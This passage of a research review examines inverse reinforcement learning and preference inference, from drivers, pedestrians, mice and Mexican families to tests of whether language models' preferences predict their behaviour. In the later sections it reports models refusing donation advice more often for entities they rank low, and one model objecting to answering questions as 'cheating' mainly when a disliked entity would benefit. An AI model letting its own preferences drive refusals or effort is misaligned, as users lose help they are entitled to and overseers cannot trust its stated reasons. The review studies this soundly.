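The third reward predicts the right route more often than the first two, but its log loss is about seven times theirs. When it is wrong, it often assigns almost no probability to the route the driver took. This doesn't matter for an app that recommends a single route, but it does matter for estimating how likely a driver is to take a given street.

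The separate values also show that a learned reward may contain more than preferences. On one road in Nottingham, the map marked a gated segment as private, although the gate is never closed. The fitted reward gave that segment a large positive value, which offset the map's error. This makes the routes more accurate, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer roads with gates.

These rewards may also not reflect people's own preferences. The trips come from people who had the app's navigation switched on, so some of them were probably following its suggestions. Accepting a suggested route is weak evidence of what a driver would have chosen alone.

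Barnes and colleagues fitted a separate reward for each region, not for each person. When they swapped rewards among five cities, accuracy usually fell, with the largest drop (9.1%) between Barcelona and Syracuse. They suggest fitting personal rewards as future work. Privacy rules prevent them from releasing the data, so outsiders can't try this on the same trips.

Barnes and colleagues' algorithm assumes that a driver chooses noisily among all routes for the next few steps and follows the single best route after that. Ten steps gave the best accuracy, but with the simplest reward the algorithm beat the whole-route model by only 0.3 percentage points. They suggest that people may likewise consider every nearby option and approximate the rest, but such a small gain is weak evidence about how people plan.

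### Crossing a road with limited foresight

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested planning more directly in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They fitted a separate reward to each participant, so their results are evidence about whether a reward predicts a particular person's behaviour. They also compared their models with a behavioural clone.

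In the first of two tasks, 52 people guided a figure across a series of roads within 30 seconds. At each step they could move in one of four directions or wait. They scored points for progress and for finishing early, and lost points if a car hit the figure. In the second task, 47 people drove along a three-lane road and tried to overtake every other car. Their score grew with the square of their speed. They crashed in 72% of all runs.

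Kim and colleagues held out whole runs. All participants saw the same 40 street maps in the first task and the same 22 traffic scenarios in the second. The researchers set aside eight maps and four scenarios before any evaluation, which left about eight test runs per person.

The new method builds on AIRL, which trains a classifier to tell a demonstrator's moves from a policy's. Standard AIRL assumes that people weigh rewards over the whole future, but psychologists have found that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and fewer under time pressure. The new method therefore trains four planners for each participant, all with the same learned reward. The planners add up rewards over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps in the street task, and over the next 2.4 to 4.8 seconds in the driving task. Each planner accounts for later rewards only through an estimate that it learns separately.

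A second network, the router, then looks at the current situation and decides how much each planner counts:

P(a | s) = Σ w(h | s) × π_h(a | s), with the sum running over the planning depths h

Here π_h is the policy of the planner with depth h, and w(h | s) is its weight in state s. Suppose that when a car is approaching, the two-step planner steps out with probability 0.7 and the ten-step planner with probability 0.2. If the router gives them weights of 25% and 75%, the forecast probability of stepping out is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.325. The weights could be quite different on an empty road.

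Limited planning depth differs from a low discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its value, while a five-step planner doesn't include it in its sum. However, if the planner's estimate of later rewards were perfect, its depth would make no difference on average to what it learns. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the inferred depth as a proxy for foresight.

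The table gives the share of steps where the model's most likely action was the one the person took, followed by the log loss.

| Model | Street task | Driving task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9%, 15.67 | 62.9%, 4.42 |
| One limited depth | 61.0%, 2.11 | 65.4%, 2.68 |
| Four depths, weights fixed within a run | 61.7%, 1.66 | 67.5%, 1.74 |
| Four depths, weights depend on the situation | 64.7%, 1.58 | 71.8%, 1.51 |
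| Time-to-collision rule | 48.5%, 1.17 | 79.4%, 0.67 |
| Behavioural clone | 68.9%, 0.95 | 79.4%, 0.62 |

The new method is better than standard AIRL. On the driving task, it had lower log loss for all 47 participants in every comparable training run. The benefit of letting foresight depend on the situation is easiest to see in accuracy, which rises from 61.7% to 64.7% in one task and from 67.5% to 71.8% in the other.

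Much of the improvement in log loss may come from mixing planners and from training the router directly on the participant's actions, rather than from foresight. A mixture gives an action almost no probability only if every heavily weighted planner does, so mixing makes forecasts less overconfident whatever the planners represent. A mixture of several standard AIRL policies would help separate this effect from foresight, but none of the baselines is such a mixture.

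All the reward-based models predict badly by an absolute standard. Giving each of the five actions equal probability would have a log loss of ln 5 = 1.61, only slightly worse than the best of these models in the street task and far better than standard AIRL. Always predicting the participants' average action rates, regardless of the situation, would beat every reward-based model in both tasks. The published rates imply that its log loss would be at most 1.27 in the street task and about 0.77 in the driving task.

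The accuracy figures for driving need the same comparison. Participants left the controls alone at 79.4% of the test steps, so a model that always predicts "do nothing" is as accurate as the clone and more accurate than every reward-based model. The clone's log loss shows that it did learn something about when people act. But the time-to-collision rule, which has 43 parameters and mostly tabulates what people do at different distances from danger, does almost as well.

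### When the models act alone

Kim and colleagues also ran rollouts, in which each fitted model acts on its own on the held-out maps. Participants crossed successfully in 51.9% of their test runs, compared with about 79% for standard AIRL's agents, 60% for the new method's agents, and 38% for the clones. An agent that crosses more safely than its demonstrator fails to predict that person's behaviour, even though an engineer would be pleased with it.

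The reward-based agents did not outperform people in the driving task. On newly drawn traffic, the new method's agents overtook every car in about 11% of runs and crashed in 83%. Participants had overtaken every car in 16% of their runs and crashed in 72%.

Neither result tests the learned reward alone, because training added some of the task's own incentives. In the street task, the agents received a bonus for getting across and penalties for collisions and for running out of time. In the driving task, they received a penalty for crashing. The crossing bonus could lead an agent to succeed more often than the participant did, whatever the participant cared about.

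A model can also outperform its demonstrator without any reward. The clones succeeded in 38% of runs when they drew their actions at random from their forecasts, but in about 59% when they always took the most likely action. Always doing so removes the occasional risky step but makes the mix of actions much less like the participant's.

The rollouts do show a weakness of cloning. In the driving task, the clones' crash rates differed from their participants' by 25.7 percentage points on average, compared with 17.0 for the new method. A driver who crashed every time would differ by 27.1 points, so the clones probably crashed in nearly every run. Small mistakes can lead a clone into situations the person never encountered, where it has no examples to copy. The penalty for crashing presumably helped the reward-based agents, so the comparison doesn't show that their learned rewards were responsible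 for the smaller difference.

### Why cloning is the baseline to beat

Training adjusts a clone to give the person's recorded actions the highest possible probability, which is also what log loss measures. A reward-based model derives its probabilities from a reward and a planner, so it can only represent behaviour that this combination allows. With plenty of data and unchanged conditions, a sufficiently flexible clone should therefore predict at least as well as a reward-based model.

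The restriction can help when data are scarce or conditions change. In one set of runs on the street task, Kim and colleagues compared accuracy on the training maps and on new maps. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 68.8% for the clone, from 70.8% to 65.0% for the new method, and from 57.0% to 54.4% for standard AIRL. The clone lost the most accuracy but remained the most accurate. This was a mild test, because the new maps followed the same rules as the old ones. Kim and colleagues did not try the rewards in an environment that works differently, and they warn against treating them as the participants' true rewards.

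How much a reward can help also depends on the task. The positions of nearby cars, which are part of the current state, largely predict whether a pedestrian will wait, but a taxi driver's next turn depends on a destination that may be miles away. Barnes and colleagues compare the sizes of a reward and a policy when each is written as a table. The reward table needs one value for each road segment, however many destinations there are, while the policy table needs a separate set of instructions for every destination. With 200 million road segments, the policy table has to cover 4 × 10¹⁶ combinations of place and destination.

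A neural network can learn what destinations have in common, so a cloned policy wouldn't need nearly that many parameters. But the network would have to run at every step of every requested route, which Barnes and colleagues consider too slow for an online service. They instead calculate the reward of each link once and then use an ordinary route-finding algorithm. They explain why a reward is convenient, but they did not train a clone, so they haven't shown that a reward predicts better.

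### Mice whose goals change

A fixed reward poorly describes an animal that gets thirsty, drinks and then grows tired, so *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) lets the reward change over time. It uses recordings of two groups of ten mice that moved freely through a dark maze for seven hours. The maze had 127 nodes, and at each one a mouse could stay, go left, go right or turn back. One group was thirsty and could find water at the end of one passage.

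Ashwood and colleagues write the reward at time t as a sum of a few goal maps, each of which gives every place in the maze a value:

R_t(s) = α₁(t) u₁(s) + α₂(t) u₂(s) + …

Here u₁ might be high only at the water and u₂ only at the entrance. The weights α change gradually, so the water can be worth a lot at the start of a run and little once the mouse has drunk. For the thirsty group, the fitted model has one map centred on the water and another on the mouse's home.

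The researchers scored runs kept out of the fit, and used such scores to choose the model's settings. They compared the model with a random policy and with two IRL methods whose reward stays fixed. These comparisons test whether letting goals change helps. They can't show whether goals predict better than habits would, because the researchers didn't compare the model with a clone. The model also uses one set of goal maps for each group of mice, even though individual mice may have had quite different priorities.

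Later models have predicted the same maze behaviour better. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models a mouse as switching between intentions, such as "thirsty" and "tired". On the 20% of runs held out for testing, its model gave the moves of both groups of mice a higher likelihood than Ashwood and colleagues' method did.

Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, object that animals' decisions depend on their history as well as their current location. For example, the water port gives water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that has just drunk has no reason to return immediately, even though its surroundings look the same as before. On animal data, their method outperformed models that leave history out.

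*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) learns from the data how much history to use. On the ten thirsty mice, it reached a test log likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues. If these are natural logs averaged over moves, it typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, compared with about 48% for the earlier method. Random guessing among four moves would give 25%.

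A held-out score also depends on which recordings the researchers use. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) points out that Ashwood and colleagues' method relies on curated runs of equal length, and warns that this selection distorts the natural statistics of behaviour. Good predictions for the selected runs may not hold for the rest of what the mice did that night.

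### Comparing the reward with other measurements

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so good forecasts don't show that the inferred reward is correct. Some researchers have therefore compared what they inferred with separate measurements.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the behaviour of mice exploring an open arena with no food or water. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average level of dopamine, a chemical involved in signalling reward, recorded in one part of the brain. This is interesting because the method used only the behaviour, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Even a perfect correlation would need interpreting, because dopamine is related to reward but doesn't measure it directly.

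Kim and colleagues compared their inferred planning depths with questionnaire scores. People with higher anxiety scores varied less in depth from one situation to another (correlation −0.295, p = 0.033), but the correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer significant after adjusting for task performance. More impulsive people shifted further towards deep planning near other cars in the driving task (0.290, p = 0.048). In the street task, this relationship was reversed and not significant. Repeated training runs also produced quite different shifts for the same driver. These correlations may reflect something real about the participants, but they are too unstable to confirm that the model has measured foresight.

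### Forecasting the effect of a school subsidy

A stronger test is to change what people stand to gain and check whether a model fitted beforehand predicts their response. Wolpin and Todd (2006) could do this in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* because the programme, PROGRESA, included a randomised experiment. PROGRESA paid families whose children attended school, and the experiment gave the subsidy to some communities and kept others as controls. Comparing the two groups measures the subsidy's effect without any model of how families decide.

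Wolpin and Todd modelled how parents decide, over many years, whether to have another child and whether to send each child to school. They used a dynamic discrete choice model, the economists' counterpart of IRL. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues, 2021) proves that the IRL method used for the taxi drivers is a special case of an approach built on economists' random utility theory, which attributes noise in people's choices to factors the observer can't see.

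The model was fitted without any data from after the programme began. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, the data came from the control families and from the treated families before the experiment, so no family in the data had received a subsidy.

A forecast is still possible because children in school can't earn a full wage, and wages differed between communities. Suppose children could earn 100 pesos a week in one village and 70 in another, and that 60% of children attended school in the first and 70% in the second. If the villages are otherwise alike, a weekly subsidy of 30 pesos for attending school in the first village would reduce the cost of attending from 100 pesos to 70, the same as in the second. The model would then predict that attendance rises to 70%. The real model uses the same principle but also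 has to account for family income, the children's ages and the value of future earnings.

A clone, which predicts attendance directly from a family's circumstances, can't make this forecast because the subsidy was zero for every family in the data. It would predict no change, or an arbitrary one. The economic model can represent the subsidy as money, a unit it already uses. A reward should therefore have its clearest advantage over a clone when the new incentive consists of things whose value can be inferred from the old behaviour.

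Wolpin and Todd report that the predicted effects of the programme tracked the experimental ones. This is better evidence for an inferred reward than accurate predictions on more data of the same kind, because a model that only summarised past attendance would have failed to predict those effects.

The forecast assumes that families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of wages, which the old data couldn't test. Families might respond differently to a payment that comes with conditions or goes to a different member of the household. The forecast's agreement with the experiment suggests that the assumption was close enough for this programme. It doesn't show that every part of the inferred reward was right, since errors in two parts can cancel.

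The test also concerns average effects, so a model can correctly predict that attendance will rise by ten percentage points and still be wrong about which children will go to school. The experimental data already existed when the researchers published their model, so knowledge of the results could have influenced which model they chose, even though they kept the data out of the fit.

Wolpin and Todd then used the model to compare other possible programmes and found a subsidy schedule that should increase schooling more at a similar cost. No experiment tested that schedule, so this second forecast relies on families responding to it as they did to the first schedule.

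## Predicting the behaviour of AI systems from inferred preferences

The PROGRESA experiment tested whether preferences inferred from old choices could predict how families would respond to a new incentive. The same kind of test is much easier to run on a language model. The model can answer thousands of questions, each in a new conversation with no memory of the others, and a researcher can change one sentence of a question and keep the rest the same.

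The common design has four steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes and ask which it prefers. Repeat this for many pairs.
2. Fit a utility, which is a number for each outcome. The larger the gap between two outcomes, the more likely the model should be to choose the higher one.
3. Check how well the utilities predict choices between pairs left out of the fit.
4. Put the model in a different situation and check whether the utilities predict what it does there.

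### Consistent answers to one kind of question

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, carried out all four steps on seven AI models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They used outcomes from four domains. In three, each outcome saved a number of lives, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of a given nationality or religion. In the fourth, each outcome was a political policy. They fitted a separate utility function for each AI model in each domain, 28 in all, using a Thurstonian model, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

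Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 and ranged from 0.889 to 1.000 across individual fits. Each model's answers were therefore mostly consistent with a single ranking. A model that chose A over B and B over C would nearly always choose A over C, even if the fit had not included that pair.

As with chess moves, the score is easier to judge when compared with that of a simple rule. Always guessing that the model will save the larger number of lives would presumably work well in three of the domains. No such simple rule exists for the policies, and the accuracy there was still 0.921.

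### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In the fourth step, Zhou and Ackerman used the outcomes as prizes. They told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, technical incident report or translation from Chinese, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. They ran each task with two prompts that differed only in whether the prize came from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the prizes, and the majority decided which was better.

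If the prizes worked as incentives, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half of the 8,400 comparisons. The table gives the result and those of three control experiments. The percentages leave out ties.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---:|
| Preferred outcome as the prize | Less preferred outcome as the prize | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
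| A plea to perform well | No plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" (etc.) | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| A harmful cause as the prize | No prize | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The preferred prize made no reliable difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea improved the text in 25 of them. So the models could write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the improvement. The plea made incident reports 66 words longer on average, compared with less than two words for the preferred prize.

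Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the prizes were too small. Larger gaps in utility between the two prizes did not produce more wins, and offering to save 1,000 people did not improve the writing compared with offering nothing. Letting the models reason before writing the essay didn't change the result either.

The prize did affect quality when the causes were harmful, which complicates the conclusion. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before the judging. The weaker texts might be partial refusals, or they might reflect a real dislike of the outcome. In the three domains about saving lives, even the less preferred prize was good, so the main experiment mostly compared good outcomes with better ones and could have missed a motive that works only against bad outcomes. The researchers also left out the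 most advanced models because of the cost.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

The UK AI Security Institute found that models' preferences predict some kinds of behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured the preferences of five models among 72 entities that a user might donate to. They asked about all 2,556 pairs, five times each, and converted the answers to Elo ratings. When the models ranked 36 of the entities directly, those rankings correlated with the Elo rankings at 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then observed the models in separate conversations.

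| Behaviour | Rank correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice (more often for less preferred entities) | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly to win money for an entity | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, not significant in two |

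The first correlation is the highest but probably the least surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions. The pairwise prompt also stated that the user understood the decision to be subjective, which may have led the model to use its own preferences.

The refusals are more interesting because nobody had asked the models to express preferences that way. But controversy might explain both an organisation's low rank and the refusals, without the low rank causing the refusals. The reasons the models gave for refusing were also unreliable. One model was more likely to object that answering reading questions would be cheating when correct answers would benefit an entity it ranked low.

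In the reading test, as in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the preferred outcome depended on good work. The effects were tiny. The model with the strongest positive correlation answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 questions in 9,427. One model tended to do slightly better for entities it preferred less. On harder tasks, which involved searching the web or solving hacking puzzles, Slama and colleagues found no significant differences, but they tested only ten entities and warn that they could have missed a small effect. Zhou and Ackerman's interval, which reaches 53.6%, is also consistent with a small effect.

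### From questionnaires to games

Preferences may also fail to carry over from one set of choices to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' answers to standard questions about sharing with their play in three games.

In each round of a game, the model and a scripted partner receive 10 tokens each. In the public goods game, each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined. In the collective-risk game, if the players contribute too little, both may lose part of what they kept. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Every game also has a stated effect on the environment, and the prompt includes the partner's strategy.

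The researchers inferred how much each model cared about four things:

utility = m × [(1 − a) × own earnings + a × partner's earnings] − q × difference in earnings + e × environment

Here m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is altruism, the share of the money weight that goes to the partner.

The method fits these weights together with a model of imperfect decisions. The agent may discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, repeat its last action, choose noisily, or act at random. If ω is the probability of looking only one round ahead and ε the probability of acting at random, then

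P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full(action) + ω × P_one(action)] + ε / number of actions

P_full and P_one are the noisy choice probabilities from planning over the whole game and over one round, respectively. A model that contributes little might be selfish, or it might not plan far enough ahead to account for the later benefits. Fitting preferences and planning together tests whether the data favour one explanation or leave both plausible.

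Abels and colleagues first fitted the utility to 15 questionnaire tasks, in which the models divided money or paid for environmental benefits. Without special instructions, all three models valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own, so a was near 0.5. In the games, a was close to 0, and the weight on the environment was usually much lower too.

Suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.4 to the contributor, for a net loss of 0.6, and gives the partner 0.8. Leaving aside equality and the environment, an agent with a = 0.5 values contributing a token at 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1, so it contributes all 10. An agent with a = 0 values it at −0.6 and contributes nothing. A forecaster who assumed a = 0.5 for the second agent would underestimate its earnings by 6 tokens.

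The real forecasts were wrong in the same way. The researchers used the questionnaire fit to predict choices in the last round, and the models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games. Poor planning can't explain this, since there is nothing left to plan for in the last round.

Forecasts from one game to another worked better. The researchers gave the models 23 personas, such as one that cares only about the environment. They fitted each persona's preferences and decision errors in one game, then used the fit unchanged to predict choices in another. The benchmark was an agent that acted almost perfectly on the preferences written into the persona. The transferred fit had lower log loss than this benchmark in every comparison, and in most it predicted the model's action correctly more often.

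Log loss exaggerates that advantage, because the benchmark agent assigns nearly all the probability to one move each time and is penalised heavily when a different move occurs. The persona's instructions were also present in both games, so some of what carried over was the instruction itself. Even then, the transfer was imperfect. For the persona told to care only about the environment, e should be 1, but its average fitted value was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

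### Costs inferred from diagnoses

A choice under uncertainty depends on beliefs as well as preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked language models two separate questions about each medical case. One was how likely the disease was, and the other was whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

If p is the probability of disease, diagnosing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × FP, where FP is the cost of a false alarm. Ruling it out has an expected cost of p × FN, where FN is the cost of a missed case. If a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, diagnosing has the lower expected cost when p exceeds 1/3. A model that starts diagnosing at a reported probability of 1/3 therefore acts as if FN were twice FP. The researchers estimated these costs, and the cost of deferring, with the noisy choice formula.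 They also asked each model what costs it would use.

| Model | Decisions matched by self-reported costs | Decisions matched by fitted costs | Fitted costs, when the prompt gives the true probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

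The costs that the models reported predicted their decisions poorly. The fitted costs predicted them much better, but they had been fitted to those same decisions. In some settings, some models deferred almost every time, so a rule of "always defer" would match nearly all of their decisions there.

A harder test is whether the fitted costs predict the effect of a new prompt. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and predicted how much the models' decisions would improve if they complied fully. The predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvements. When the researchers instead gave the models the true probability of disease, and predicted the effect by changing only the models' beliefs, the correlation was −0.26. The accurate probability had also changed the costs the models acted on, and the models became much less inclined to defer. Refitting the costs after each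 prompt raised the two correlations to 0.91 and 0.75, but by then the researchers had already seen the decisions they were explaining.

### Predicting decisions from a belief

When the prompt states the model's goal, a forecaster only has to infer its belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well a single number for that belief accounts for the model's answers. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision.

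They assumed that all 16 answers reflect one hidden belief z between 0 and 1. In one version of their model, the probability of saying yes when the prompt sets a threshold τ is

logit P(yes) = α + β × (logit z − logit τ)

where logit x = ln(x / (1 − x)). Suppose the answers to the three likelihood questions suggest that z is 0.4, and that α = 0 and β = 3. If the prompt says to test a patient when the chance of disease is above one third, the predicted probability of a yes is 0.70. With a threshold of 20%, it rises to 0.95.

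For the most capable models, the belief inferred from one group of answers predicted the other group well. On new cases, the forecasts ordered 80% to 95% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecasts also stayed accurate in a domain left out of the fit, and when the prompt expressed the threshold in a new way. For example, a threshold of one third can be expressed as a bet at 2 to 1, or as an instruction that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

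Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. They often had to be more confident before saying yes when the question was framed as a bet. For the best models, asking for a probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined.

These are some of the most successful forecasts of language model behaviour in a new setting, but the prompt stated the threshold or payoffs in 12 of the 13 decisions, so the forecasts relied on the model following instructions rather than on an inferred preference. Still, measuring beliefs removes one obstacle to prediction. Bellot and colleagues proved that unknown beliefs can make even a rational AI with a known goal unpredictable.

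The belief also depends partly on the particular run of the model. Smolin and Wilder let two models write out several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning came before. Earlier answers from a run will therefore predict that run better than answers from another copy of the same model will.

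### A language model with a known reward

None of these studies can compare the inferred preferences with true ones. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, came closer by applying IRL to language models whose training reward they had chosen. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic text, used it as the reward to train two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to be less toxic, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs.

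The method compares non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the model before training. It looks for a reward, computed as a weighted sum of the language model's internal features, that scores the non-toxic text higher by a clear margin. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

The researchers also ran a version of the rollout test by training new models on the recovered rewards. On one test, 5.6% of the smaller model's outputs were toxic before training, 4.2% after training on the original reward and 4.1% after training on the recovered reward. For the larger model, the figures were 6.8%, 6.1% and 6.1%.

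This check can establish that IRL finds the general direction of a simple, known training goal. The result did depend on the model's behaviour, since the reward recovered from the smaller model was right only 50% of the time when the original training had gone badly. If the method had merely learned to recognise toxicity from being told which texts to favour, the quality of that training should not have mattered.

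The check can't show that the recovered reward is the original one. The recovered rewards matched the sentences' toxicity labels slightly better than the original reward did, so they can't be exact copies of it. Joselowitz and colleagues also obtained eight rewards that classified toxicity about equally well but gave quite different scores. They consider this variety useful because a developer can choose among the rewards, but it is a problem for predicting behaviour because forecasts depend on a reward's scale.

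In principle, a language model offers better data than a mouse, because a researcher can read its output probabilities directly. The training included a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is the strength of that penalty and training had reached its optimum, then for each prompt

reward(text) = λ × ln(probability after training / probability before) + constant

Suppose training raised the probability of a polite reply from 10% to 30% and lowered that of a rude one from 10% to 5%. The polite reply's reward would then exceed the rude one's by λ × ln 6, or about 1.79λ. Real training stops short of the optimum, so this calculation describes how training changed the model and only approximates what it rewarded. Even if training reached the optimum, someone would still have to test whether the inferred reward predicts what the model does on unfamiliar prompts.

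### Why preferences may not carry over

A held-out accuracy of 0.944 and an agreement of 0.91 between two ranking methods are hard to reconcile with the models having no stable preferences at all. But a preference can be stable in one setting and different in another. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and every model shifted in the same direction.

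Such shifts are regular enough to model. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what language models would say about, for instance, a friend's bad cake. They fitted weights for being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. The weights moved as expected when the prompt asked for honesty or kindness. On held-out answers, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, which are a weak baseline. A forecaster may therefore need to infer preferences in a setting close to the one being forecast, as Abels and colleagues did when they went from game to game.

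A second possibility is that the preferences are real but the behavioural model is wrong. The prediction that better prizes will produce better essays assumes that the language model believes the prize is real and adjusts its effort accordingly. It might instead think the sponsor is fictional, or recognise the prompt as an experiment. In the LessWrong discussion *do llms have desires*, a defender of this kind of experiment concedes that it is tricky to make a task realistic without hinting at the desired behaviour. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may make them work equally hard for any cause. Zhou and Ackerman's plea shows that the models could have tried harder, but a model might respond only to direct requests for effort.

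Zhou and Ackerman favour a third explanation, that the pairwise questions measure something other than motivation. A model may judge one outcome to be better, as people do in the text it learned from, without that judgement motivating anything else it does. This would explain why rankings predict donation advice, which is also a judgement, but hardly predict the quality of work. It may also explain why models that divide money fairly in a questionnaire play selfishly in a game. This explanation accounts for more of the results than the other two, but the models would have written the same essays if they had not believed in the prizes.

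Two experiments could separate the explanations:

| Experiment | Preferences change with the setting | The model doubts the prize | The answers are judgements, not motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the pairwise questions again inside the essay prompt | The ranking changes | The ranking stays the same | The ranking stays the same |
| Make the prize more believable | Quality still doesn't follow the original ranking | Quality begins to follow the ranking | Quality still doesn't follow the ranking |

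Smolin and Wilder's method could show whether the second experiment had worked. It would infer the probability the model assigns to the sponsor paying from the model's answers to several questions.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction in two models' internal activity that predicts which of two tasks they will choose and tracks their preferences as prompts change. Researchers could strengthen activity along this direction while a model writes essays for a prize. If the model's choices between outcomes changed but its essays didn't, the direction would be involved in choosing but not in effort.

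The most direct test would be to train one model to pursue a particular outcome through its work and another only to say it prefers that outcome when asked. Both would give the same answers to the pairwise questions, but only the first should write better essays when that outcome is the prize. If the essay experiment didn't detect this difference, its null result for ordinary models would mean little.
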